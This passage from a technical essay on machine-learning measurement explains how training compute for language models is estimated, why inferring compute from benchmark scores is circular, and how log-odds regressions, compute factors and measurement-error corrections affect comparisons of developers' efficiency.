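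Mertens and colleagues took their figures for GPT-4.5 and some other closed models from Thompson's LifeArchitect table. Thompson says he estimates a model's size from its price, its benchmark gains, its developer's chips, comparisons with open-weight models, rumors, and private conversations with laboratories. When his table shows 2 trillion parameters, he means roughly 1 to 3 trillion, and perhaps as many as 4 trillion.

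An error in size can grow when it becomes an error in compute. Thompson's first guess at the number of tokens comes from multiplying the parameters by a typical ratio, which he then adjusts using whatever the laboratory has disclosed. If the ratio is r and he makes no adjustment,

compute = 6 × parameters × (r × parameters) = 6r × parameters²

so an estimate of size that is twice too high produces an estimate of compute that is four times too high. LifeArchitect's page on *GPT-5* gives that model between 300 billion and 3 trillion parameters and about 114 trillion tokens. Even with the tokens fixed, its compute would be anywhere from 2 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and lower still if GPT-5 activates only some of its parameters.

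Thompson's one clear success is his 2025 estimate that Grok 3 and Grok 4 had 3 trillion parameters each, which xAI's chief executive confirmed that November. But both models share the same underlying model, so this is closer to one correct guess than two. The confirmation also covered only the number of parameters, not the tokens or the compute.

### Inferring size from factual knowledge

A more systematic approach is to measure how much factual knowledge a model stores. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) starts from the idea that a model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem but has to store an obscure fact, such as the year a small museum opened. Storing facts takes parameters, so a model that stores more obscure facts should be larger.

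Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open-weight models of known size. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Li then used this relationship to estimate the size of closed models from their accuracy. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

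The estimates have changed a great deal. The first version, as Thompson reproduces it, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Li had subtracted points for wrong answers but raised any negative total at each difficulty level to zero. Small models often guess wrong, so this rule raised their scores and flattened the line, which made a high score correspond to a much larger model. Critics reran the code without the rule and without questions they found ambiguous or wrong. They got about 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5 and warned against trusting that number either.

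Li has since dropped the penalty for wrong answers and removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions. Li's estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 4.0 to 0.74 trillion, while the estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 1.2 to 3.0 trillion. Thompson had cited Li's original estimate of 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6 as a match for his own figure of about 5 trillion, but Li's revised estimate is 1.6 trillion.

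Refusals are another problem, because a model that declines to answer gets no credit for what it knows. Scores rise 16 points per tenfold increase in model size, so losing ten points to refusals makes a model look about four times smaller. Without extended thinking, the estimated size of Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8. Li attributes this to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

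A more basic limitation for a regression on training compute is that the method estimates total parameters, whereas compute depends on active parameters. Among mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters explain 67% of the variation in accuracy and active parameters only 41%. To estimate compute, an analyst would still need the share of parameters that are active and the number of training tokens. The method is best used to check whether a rumored model size is plausible.

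### Why compute inferred from scores is circular

When Epoch AI has too little information for either standard method, it sometimes estimates a closed model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute it already has, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the closed model's score. The estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out models one at a time and found an average error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

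That accuracy is good enough for many purposes, but not for a regression of scores on compute. Suppose a model's true compute is C and its residual is e:

score = a + b · log₁₀(C) + e

Working backward from the score gives an inferred compute of

log₁₀(inferred C) = (score − a)/b = log₁₀(C) + e/b

When the analyst puts the inferred compute back into the equation, the predicted score equals the actual score, so the residual is zero. Birch, the invented model that scores 146 with 10²⁵ FLOP, would get an inferred compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the data would no longer show its fourfold efficiency.

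The same thing happens with real models. In Epoch AI's test, DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 4.6 × 10²⁴. That 4.6-fold error is the model's compute factor relative to the fitted curves. If DeepSeek had kept its training details secret, an analyst using the estimate would have concluded that the company was no more efficient than average.

In practice the residual is rarely exactly zero, because the analyst may use different benchmarks or fit the curve to different models. The inferred compute still depends on the efficiency of the models used to fit the curves. Epoch AI used only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, so each closed model it estimated this way is assigned roughly the same efficiency as those models. A regression with many such points will also look more precise than it is, because the estimation method places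 them close to the line.

Epoch AI's documentation says that analysts should exclude these estimates from any study of benchmarks and compute, and that the database field "Training compute estimation method" identifies them. The estimates are acceptable in analyses that don't otherwise use benchmark scores. For example, in a study of how fast training compute was growing in China and elsewhere, Epoch AI inferred compute for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but at the time kept the figures out of its main dataset.

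Circularity can also enter indirectly, and a filter may miss it. Epoch AI's speculative figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4 is based partly on how much larger the model probably was than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose compute Epoch AI had inferred from benchmark scores. The estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2 combine benchmark scores with hardware evidence. Thompson bases his guesses at model size partly on gains in MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test that Mertens and colleagues use as their measure of capability. As a check, they repeated their analysis without the 16 models they had taken from his site.

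Epoch AI also does not infer compute from scores in some cases. It gave no estimate for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model was newer than those used to fit the curves, so progress shared across developers would have been mistaken for extra compute. It gave no estimate for OpenAI's o1 or o3 because reasoning models gain capability from the computation they do while answering.

### What the usual figure leaves out

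The formula 6 × parameters × training tokens estimates the pre-training compute for the run that produced the released model. It leaves out several other uses of compute that can raise the model's score.

Post-training is all training after pre-training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 5,000 chip-hours of post-training out of a total of 2.788 million, or 0.2%. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI estimated that post-training used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the models they started from.

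The sixfold rule doesn't work well for reinforcement learning. A model may generate many attempts for each one it learns from, and every generated token costs about two operations per active parameter before any learning takes place. A better count is

post-training compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens generated + 6 × active parameters × tokens trained on

though developers seldom publish either number of tokens.

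Synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, similarly adds compute. If a model with 200 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of training data, it performs about 4 × 10²³ operations, an eighth of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. Training that model may have taken far more. DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into DeepSeek-V3 from a model in its R1 series, and its figures for V3 don't include the teacher's compute. There is no agreed rule for how much of a teacher's compute to count. Counting all of it for every student would count the same operations repeatedly, while counting none would make students look more efficient than they are.

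Compute estimates also usually leave out experiments and failed runs. DeepSeek states that its widely quoted cost of $5.576 million excludes earlier research and tests of the design and data. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted on LifeArchitect's page on *GPT-5*, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had made at least two large training runs for its next model, both of which fell short of expectations. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. It is reasonable to exclude experiments from a model's training compute, since one experiment can inform many models. But what a developer learns from experiments improves its recipe, so part of a positive residual may come from compute that the regression didn't count.

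The databases also differ in what they count. Epoch AI includes the pre-training of any base model a developer builds on but records fine-tuning (later training on a narrower task) in a separate column. Mertens and colleagues add fine-tuning tokens where developers disclose them and otherwise use pre-training tokens alone. Combining the two sources without adjustment would give some models a more complete total than others.

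### GPT-5 and the return to post-training

Leaving out post-training did little harm while it used little compute and had a modest effect. This changed with reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet performed better on many useful tasks, such as programming and search. Previous GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before.

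Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Researchers then found reasoning techniques that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these techniques could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute.

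In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance for $20 million and $2 million. Total spending falls from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine. A regression with a slope of ten points per tenfold increase would predict a score almost ten points lower for the cheaper model. Its actual score is the same, so its residual would be nearly +10.

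Adding the missing post-training compute to the total wouldn't solve the problem, because the two kinds of compute had very different returns at the time. If the developer tripled its post-training spending from $2 million to $6 million, total spending would rise by only 2%, and a regression on total compute would predict a gain of less than a tenth of a point. By Epoch AI's account, the gain would be at least as large as the gain from tripling pre-training, which is nearly five points. An analyst should therefore record pre-training and post-training compute separately and, with enough data, estimate a slope for each.

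The tenfold figure is only a rough guide, since Epoch AI warns that it rests on limited data and varies by benchmark. The underlying estimate is by Ho and Berg, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares the improvement to the introduction of the transformer, "at least on some benchmarks". An index with many mathematics and programming tests would probably show a larger effect than one built on factual recall.

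In a regression, the effect of reasoning techniques would have looked like an advantage for OpenAI while it was the only developer selling reasoning models, and like shared progress as other developers adopted the techniques. Mertens and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding ten reasoning models, including o1. Nearly all the leading models now reason, so an analyst studying the current frontier can't exclude them and needs at least a term that marks which models reason.

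The imbalance between pre-training and post-training was also temporary. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing compute for reasoning post-training tenfold every four months, which would soon make it a large part of the total. Partly for that reason, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5.

### A protocol for recording estimates

An analyst can prevent most of these errors by recording how each number came about, along with the number itself.

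1. Write down the inputs: total parameters, active parameters, tokens, chip type, chip-hours, number format and utilization. Leave unknown inputs blank.
2. Calculate pre-training compute from active parameters and tokens. If chip-hours are available, calculate it again from the hardware, and reject any figure that requires a chip to exceed its peak speed.
3. Record post-training compute separately, and list any teacher models or synthetic data.
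4. Give a range as well as a central estimate. If there is nothing better to go on, use Epoch AI's factors of 3, 10 and 31.
5. Note whether benchmark scores influenced the estimate at any stage, including through an estimate for another model.
6. Record the source and the date. Epoch AI's list gives Grok 3 as 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the Epoch AI data cited earlier gives about 3.5 × 10²⁶.

For the two models discussed most above, the records would look like this:

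| Entry | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, total and active | 671 billion and 37 billion | Undisclosed |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | Undisclosed |
| Hardware | 2.664 million H800 hours | 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days |
| Method | Operations, checked against chip-hours | Hardware, at an assumed 35% utilization |
| Pre-training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
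| Range | Within a factor of 3 at most | About 1 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Post-training | 0.2% of chip-hours | Unknown |
| Left out | Experiments and the R1-series teacher | Experiments and earlier runs |
| Influenced by benchmark scores | No | No |
| Source | DeepSeek's report, December 2024 | Epoch AI's spending analysis |

The main regression should include only models whose compute estimates don't rely on benchmark scores. This may leave very few from Anthropic. Of the five Claude models on Epoch AI's list, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an estimate based mainly on cost. The analyst should then report that there are too few models to estimate Anthropic's efficiency. An estimate that used compute inferred from benchmark scores would mostly reflect the models used to fit the curves relating scores to compute.

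The analyst can carry the uncertainty into the results by repeating the regression many times, each time drawing every model's compute from its range. Each repetition should draw one error for each developer as a whole and another for each model, because some errors are shared. If an analyst overestimates OpenAI's usual utilization, every OpenAI estimate based on hardware will be too high, and adding more OpenAI models won't average the error away. A shared threefold overestimate would lower OpenAI's apparent advantage by almost five points at the invented slope.

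## Fitting the curve and reading a residual

Once every model has a score and a compute estimate, the analyst chooses what shape of curve to fit, and every residual depends on that choice. The curve's slope also affects the result when the analyst restates a residual as a multiple of compute.

### Why raw scores need a transformation

On the four-option science test GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI found that accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A straight line with that slope through this point predicts a score of 8% at 10²² FLOP, although guessing alone gives 25%, and a score of 104% at 10³⁰ FLOP.

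The line also misleads before it reaches impossible values. It counts a rise from 50% to 62% the same as a rise from 86% to 98%, but the second eliminates six-sevenths of the model's remaining errors.

Log-odds solve both problems. For a score p, written as a fraction, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. They are zero at 50% and have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line can't run off the scale. The regression becomes

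ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b · log₁₀(compute) + residual

The slope, b, is now the number of log-odds units that each tenfold increase in compute adds. With a slope of 0.79, one of the estimates that Mertens and colleagues report, a tenfold increase multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by e^0.79, or 2.2, wherever the model starts. In percentage points, the gain is largest near the middle:

| Score before | Log-odds before | Log-odds after ten times the compute | Score after |
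|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.94 | −2.15 | 10% |
| 25% | −1.10 | −0.31 | 42% |
| 50% | 0 | 0.79 | 69% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.99 | 95% |

The analyst should correct scores for guessing first, since the formula assumes that a very weak model scores close to zero. Another option is to build the lowest and highest possible scores, g and h, into the curve:

score = g + (h − g) / (1 + e^−(a + b · log₁₀(compute)))

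The correction changes the slope considerably. Around a score of 45% on GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI's slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute is about 0.5 log-odds units without the correction and about 0.8 with it. Either version is usable, but the residual and the slope have to come from the same one.

Log-odds magnify noise near the ends of the scale. A rise from 95% to 97% is 0.53 units, about the same as a rise from 50% to 63%. The curve is also symmetric around 50%, which real scores may not be. Mertens and colleagues refitted their data with two asymmetric versions of the curve and got very similar results, so the exact shape seems to matter little for models in the middle of a test's range.

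### How researchers came to fit many developers together

Owen (2024) fitted curves to the benchmark scores of public models from different developers to study how predictable those scores are. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the S-shaped logistic curve was the most accurate of the ways he tried to link scale to scores. Ho and colleagues summarize his main finding as moderate predictability, and add that he found forecasting hardest before models reach the steep part of the curve, when scores have barely begun to rise.

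Ruan and colleagues tried to explain why predictions from compute are only moderately good. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, they collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families, such as the Llama 2 models of different sizes, and used principal component analysis to look for a few underlying capabilities. Three components accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first, a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80%. The second emphasized mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming.

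Their model has two steps:

capabilities = θ · log(compute) + ν

log-odds of a score = β · capabilities + α

Each family has its own θ and ν, so families can differ in their starting level and in how much they gain from extra compute. All families share β and α, so two models with the same capabilities should get the same score on a new task, regardless of the compute each used. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, which explained over 90% of its variation.

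Ruan and colleagues tested their method by fitting it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, or 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, and predicting the scores of the other 30. They chose tasks that earlier researchers had thought unpredictable, such as unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction. Predictions from the capability components were much more accurate than predictions from compute alone. In May 2024 the researchers also published predictions for future models, which held up well for those released over the next four months, including Llama 3.1 405B.

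The result shows that compute predicts well within a family but poorly across families. It doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because the components come from benchmark scores. The method therefore predicts some scores from others, and a model's scores already reflect how well its developer used compute.

### The slopes that researchers have found

Epoch AI's 12-point slope on GPQA Diamond applies only above 10²⁴ FLOP. Most smaller models did no better than chance, and some did worse because they failed to follow the answer format. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a competition mathematics dataset, scores rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, with much more scatter.

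These fits appear to date from early 2025, since the newest models mentioned with them are DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3. They leave out OpenAI's o1 and many other top performers because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. They also don't adjust for release date, although Epoch AI notes that newer models outperform older ones with the same compute, a difference visible in the underlying MATH Level 5 scores.

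| Models compared | Compute (FLOP) | Scores | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, both July 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 39% and 45% | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B, both April 2024 | 7.2 × 10²³ and 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 8% and 22% | 13 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, February 2024, and Qwen2.5 72B, September 2024 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ and 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 19% and 58% | 50 |

The two models in each Llama pair were released on the same date, but Alibaba had seven months to improve its methods between the two Qwen models. The last column includes that improvement as if it came from compute. Qwen2.5 72B also scored 58%, while Llama 3 70B, released five months earlier, scored 22% with almost exactly the same compute. Switching to log-odds would not help, because it only changes the shape of the curve and the problem is a missing variable.

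A capability index needs no further transformation because the method that builds it has already passed the scores through an S-shaped curve, so Ho and colleagues fit a straight line to their index. They estimated the slope within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four members trained on the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168 units per natural-log unit of compute. Since ln(10) is about 2.3, that is 0.39 units per tenfold increase. A single line through all models with compute estimates gave a steeper slope of 0.51.

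GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on this index and 24 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The two slopes therefore convert to about 9 and 12 ECI points per tenfold increase in training compute, close to the invented slope of ten in the earlier examples.

Ho and colleagues expected the line through all models to be too steep, because it ignores release dates. Their within-family estimate avoids this bias but depends on twelve models. The slope was 0.46 per tenfold increase in compute for Llama 2 but only 0.28 for Llama 3.1, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. In ECI points, the slopes range from about 6 to 11. A model five ECI points above the line would have a compute factor of about 3 at the steeper slope and 6 at the shallower one.

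### The average model and the best models

All these fits describe the average model at each level of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates what the best models achieve. It fits an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores, so about 2% of models at any level of compute should lie above the curve.

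For each model above the curve, the fitting method adds a penalty of 0.98 times the model's distance from the curve. For models below, the multiplier is only 0.02. Because the penalty at a given distance is 49 times as large above the curve, the fitted curve ends up with few models above it.

The best of 500 models will usually beat the best of five even if compute has no effect, so fitting only the best score at each level of compute would be simpler but less reliable. The best score can also be an outlier. One model based on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 8%. The researchers didn't establish the cause, but they mention overfitting to the benchmark and leaked questions as possible causes.

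Their main data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that tested open-weight models under the same conditions until March 2025. They divided the models into four periods, fitted a curve to each of the first three, and checked what share of the next period's models fell at or below it. On four of six benchmarks, that share stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The four were the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the science test GPQA, and two reasoning tests, BBH and MUSR. The curve moved upward on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. The misses were largest for models from the third quarter of 2024, the first test period.

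A margin of two percentage points allows 4% of later models to lie above the curve, twice the intended share. A flat line that ignores compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 points for the S-shaped curve. On the penalty measure, which also takes distance into account, the curve did about 21% better than the flat line. Compute clearly helps to predict the best scores, but the coverage test alone is weak evidence of how much.

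A longer test used about 2,400 additional open-weight models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old curves still marked an approximate upper limit on most benchmarks. The main exception was again MATH Level 5, where the gains were mostly at high compute. In a separate fit by model size, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the whole period, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. An analyst can therefore reuse a fitted curve for a year or more on knowledge tests, but should refit it often on mathematics tests.

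The results for closed frontier models are less clear. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to public leaderboards of these models, the best scores rose with compute on GPQA Diamond but not on MATH Level 5 or a mock AIME mathematics exam. Epoch AI's average line on MATH Level 5 does rise, so the two methods can lead to different conclusions about whether scores on a given test rise with compute at all.

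Almost every model has a negative residual from the 98th-percentile curve, which measures how far the model falls short of the best known practice. In this study, best practice mostly means the best post-training, because the leaderboard includes hundreds of modified versions of the same base models. Llama 3 8B alone accounts for more than 600 entries, all with the same pre-training compute.

The average curve is the natural choice for estimating a developer effect, provided the sample consists of comparable developers. If the sample is full of models modified by amateurs, any large laboratory will look efficient. The upper curve is better for judging what a developer with limited compute could achieve, such as whether it could reach a particular score with a tenth of a rival's compute.

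### From a residual to a compute factor

A residual in log-odds means little to most readers, so researchers convert it into a compute factor, M. For a model with compute C and residual e, M is the multiple of C at which the curve predicts the model's actual result:

a + b · log₁₀(M · C) = a + b · log₁₀(C) + e

Since log₁₀(M · C) = log₁₀(M) + log₁₀(C), most of the terms cancel:

b · log₁₀(M) = e, so M = 10^(e/b)

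Mertens and colleagues use this formula for individual models and for the effects of developers and release periods. Ruan and colleagues earlier calculated a similar quantity, the training compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model. Dividing that compute by the given model's own training compute gives a compute factor relative to Llama 2.

If a model's predicted score is 50% and its actual score is 65%, the predicted log-odds are 0 and the actual log-odds are ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, so the residual is 0.62. At a slope of 0.79, M = 10^(0.62/0.79), or about 6, which means the model performs like a typical model with about six times its compute.

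Mertens and colleagues estimated two other slopes from the larger and smaller models of major developers. The last column below shows the formula's results at both ends of each slope's 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Models used to estimate the slope | Slope | Compute factor for the same residual | Range from the slope's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 models | 0.79 | 6 | 3.4 to 32 |
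| Major developers, larger models | 0.47 | 21 | 8 to about 380 |
| Major developers, smaller models | 1.10 | 3.7 | 2.5 to 10 |

The model and its score are the same in every row, but the compute factor varies widely because the slope is in the denominator of an exponent. A small slope means that compute appears to add little capability, so only a huge amount of extra compute could account for a 15-point advantage. If the slope were zero, no amount could, and the compute factor would be infinite.

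The compute factor also grows exponentially with the residual, so doubling the residual squares the factor. A residual of 1.24 gives a factor of about 37 at a slope of 0.79 and more than 400 at 0.47. The same advantage in percentage points can produce very different factors depending on where it falls on the scale. At a slope of 0.79, the 15-point advantage in the middle of the scale gives a factor of about 6, while a model that scores 95% when the curve predicts 80% has a residual of 1.56 and a factor of about 94.

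A very large compute factor may therefore come from a shallow slope or a score near the ceiling. It is safest to compare residuals from two studies in log-odds, or after converting both sets to compute factors at the same slope.

### How errors in compute flatten the slope

Random errors in the compute estimates make the fitted slope too shallow, an effect called regression dilution. Some of the models with the highest recorded compute will be there partly because the analyst overestimated it. Those models score lower than their recorded compute would suggest, which pulls down the right-hand end of the line. Models whose compute was underestimated pull up the left-hand end in the same way.

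*Reflection on modern methods*, a paper on measurement error in medical research, gives the size of the effect:

fitted slope = true slope × λ, where λ = V / (V + E)

V is the variance of true log compute across the models, and E is the variance of the errors in measured log compute. If the two are equal, the fitted slope is half the true one. Adding more models doesn't correct this, as *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) explains, because their compute figures have the same kind of error. Random errors in the capability scores add scatter but don't flatten the line.

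The data used by Mertens and colleagues give a sense of scale. The model at the 95th percentile has 1,321 times the recorded compute of the model at the 5th. If recorded compute follows a bell curve on a log scale, its standard deviation is about 0.95 tenfold steps. Epoch AI's confidence labels, read as 90% intervals, imply errors with a standard deviation of 0.29 steps for estimates good to a factor of 3, and 0.61 for estimates good to a factor of 10. Suppose the true slope is 0.79:

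| Accuracy of the compute estimates | λ | Fitted slope | Compute factor for a residual of 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0.79 | 6 |
| Within a factor of 3 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 7 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 21 |

In this example, tenfold uncertainty in the compute estimates would by itself raise a compute factor of 6 to 21. The small errors in good estimates have little effect when the sample covers such a wide range of compute. The same errors have a larger effect over a narrower range, because V is smaller. If the middle 90% of the models covered only a fiftyfold range, estimates accurate to within a factor of 3 would reduce the slope to 0.54 and raise the compute factor to 14.

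This may partly explain why Mertens and colleagues found a shallower slope among larger models, a group that includes closed models whose compute they took from outside guesses. The true slope may also be shallower at high compute, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

Flattening the slope also biases the residuals. A line that is too shallow predicts scores that are too high for models with little compute and too low for models with a lot. If the true slope is 0.79 and the fitted slope is 0.47, the line overpredicts the score of a model with a tenth of the sample's average compute by 0.32 log-odds, so the model's residual is too low by the same amount. A Chinese developer that publishes accurate figures for a small training run could therefore look less efficient than it is because the compute estimates for its American rivals are poor.

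Adding terms for developer and release date flattens the slope further, because it then depends only on the variation in compute among models with the same developer and period, while the errors in the compute estimates stay as large as before. If these terms accounted for half the variance in recorded compute, λ would fall from 0.91 to 0.81 for estimates accurate to within a factor of 3, and from 0.59 to 0.18 for estimates accurate to within a factor of 10. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) adds that the error usually biases the coefficients of the other variables too, which in this regression include the developer effects.

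An analyst who knows the size of the errors can correct the fitted slope by dividing it by λ. According to *Regression dilution bias*, this correction assumes that the errors are unrelated to both the true values and the outcome. Estimating compute from benchmark scores violates the second assumption and can make the slope steeper.

Some errors in compute estimates don't flatten the slope much. Suppose an analyst knows how many chips each developer used and for how long, and assumes 35% utilization for all of them. If actual utilization varies around 35% for reasons unrelated to the size of the run, true compute scatters around the recorded estimates, and the slope stays roughly correct.

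The repeated draws recommended earlier for compute estimates show how sensitive a result is, but they don't remove the flattening. Each draw adds new error to the error already in the estimate, so the average slope across the draws will be even shallower. Simulation-extrapolation, one of the corrections covered by *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, uses this effect. The analyst adds more error on purpose, measures how far the slope falls, and works backward to the slope with no error.

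In the example with tenfold uncertainty, doubling the error variance would lower the fitted slope from 0.47 to 0.33. In a simple regression, 1/slope rises linearly with the error variance. Here it rises by 0.88, from 2.15 to 3.03. Subtracting 0.88 from 2.15 gives 1.27, which corresponds to the true slope of 0.79.

### What uncertainty to report

An analyst who publishes a compute factor should also publish the residual and slope behind it, so that readers can recalculate it with a slope they trust more. The analyst should say which models the slope came from, what range of compute and dates they cover, and whether the curve describes average or top models. If M · C exceeds the training compute of every model in the sample, the compute factor depends on extrapolation.

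The interval around the compute factor should account for at least three sources of error, including the slope and the model's score. In the example, uncertainty in the slope alone gave a range of 3.4 to 32. On a 200-question test, a score of 65% has a 95% interval of about 58% to 71%, which gives compute factors from 2.6 to 14 even if the slope is exactly 0.79.

The third is the model's own compute. Since the score determines M · C, overstating C by some factor understates M by the same factor, whatever the slope. Epoch AI recorded Zhipu AI's GLM-4 at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, based on a guess at its size. Even with a perfect curve, GLM-4's compute factor would be uncertain by a factor of ten in each direction.

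To combine these errors, the analyst can draw a slope, a score and a compute value from their ranges many times, calculate M each time, and report the middle 95% of the results. The draws should use a slope corrected for flattening, or the analyst should show results for several plausible values of λ. The median is a better central figure than the mean because compute factors are heavily skewed, and a few draws with very shallow slopes can dominate the mean. If the interval includes 1, the analyst can't tell from the data whether the model uses compute better or worse than a typical model.

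## A regression on 809 models that separates developers from dates

A curve fitted to compute alone can't show whether a model lies above it because of who trained the model or because of when they did so. Mertens and colleagues add a term for each. Their equation is

log-odds of score = constant + b · log₁₀(compute) + date effect + developer effect + model effect

The date effect takes one of three values, depending on whether the model came out between October 2022 and September 2023, between October 2023 and June 2024, or between July 2024 and March 2025. The developer effect is the same for every model from one developer. The model effect is the residual.

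Estimating these terms together separates a developer's compute efficiency from the advantage of releasing later. Suppose a developer, North, released a model with log-odds of −1.0 in the first period and another with −0.3 in the last. A second developer, South, released only one model, in the last period, with log-odds of 0.1. All three models used the same compute. The difference between North's two models gives a date effect of 0.7, and the difference between the two late models gives South a lead of 0.4. Without date effects, the regression would compare South's 0.1 with North's average of −0.65 and give South a lead of 0.75. At the study's slope, South's advantage in compute efficiency would then appear ninefold instead of threefold.

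For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP by a small developer in the last period, the published coefficients give predicted log-odds of −21.10 + 0.789 × 24 + 0.692 = −1.47, which is a score of 19%. Microsoft's developer effect is 1.407, so the predicted score for a Microsoft model with the same compute and period is 48%.

### What the sample contains

The scores are from MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing. Most come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which also recorded parameter counts and upload dates but not training tokens. The researchers therefore searched developers' pages and release papers for token counts and found them for 211 base models, which account for 770 leaderboard entries. They assigned each modified version its base model's token count unless its own was available.

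The leaderboard had no closed models and lacked several of the largest open-weight ones, so the researchers added 87 models with scores from TIGER-Lab, the group that created MMLU-Pro. Developers reported some of those scores themselves. For the training compute of leading closed models, the researchers used LifeArchitect's estimates. They excluded reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering.

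The 809 models therefore provide far fewer than 809 independent observations. On average, nearly four leaderboard entries share a base model, and with it almost all of their training compute. The published standard errors are probably somewhat too small, because they allow for similarities among models from one developer but not among models that different developers built from the same base, such as two hobbyists' versions of the same Llama model.

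The regression estimates a separate effect for each of ten major developers. Microsoft, Nvidia, Alibaba's Qwen group, DeepSeek, Meta, Google and the Chinese company 01.AI each had more than three models in the data and at least one that scored above 30%. The researchers added OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI because of their well-known, high-performing models. The ten account for 122 of the 809 models. The researchers sorted all other developers into small, medium and large groups by the average training compute of their models. The small group is the reference, so its developer effect is zero.

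Many models in the reference group are probably modified versions of base models from the major developers. A hobbyist who modifies a Llama model inherits whatever efficiency Meta built into it, so Meta's developer effect will understate its advantage over small developers that train from scratch. Comparisons between two major developers don't have this problem, because the reference group cancels out.

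### How much of the variation each factor explains

The regression explains 53% of the variation in log-odds across the full sample. Mertens and colleagues divide that figure among compute, date and developer with a Shapley decomposition. This method adds the three sets of variables to the regression in each of the six possible orders and averages how much the explained share rises when each set enters. The averaging matters because major developers tend to have both more compute and better methods. In any single order, the variation that compute and developer both explain would be attributed to whichever entered first.

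Compute accounts for 32% of the variation, developer effects for 14% and dates for about 7%. The remaining 47% is unexplained differences between models. Among the ten major developers, compute accounts for 45%, developer and date together for about 19%, and 36% is unexplained.

These percentages depend on how widely compute varies in the sample. If the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles had been 36-fold instead of 1,321-fold, the variance due to compute would have been a quarter as large, even with the same slope. A study of a few similar frontier models could therefore find that compute explains very little without contradicting this one.

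### Slope and shared progress

The slope of 0.79 has a standard error of 0.19, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 1.17. More compute is clearly associated with higher scores, but the size of the effect is uncertain by almost a factor of three.

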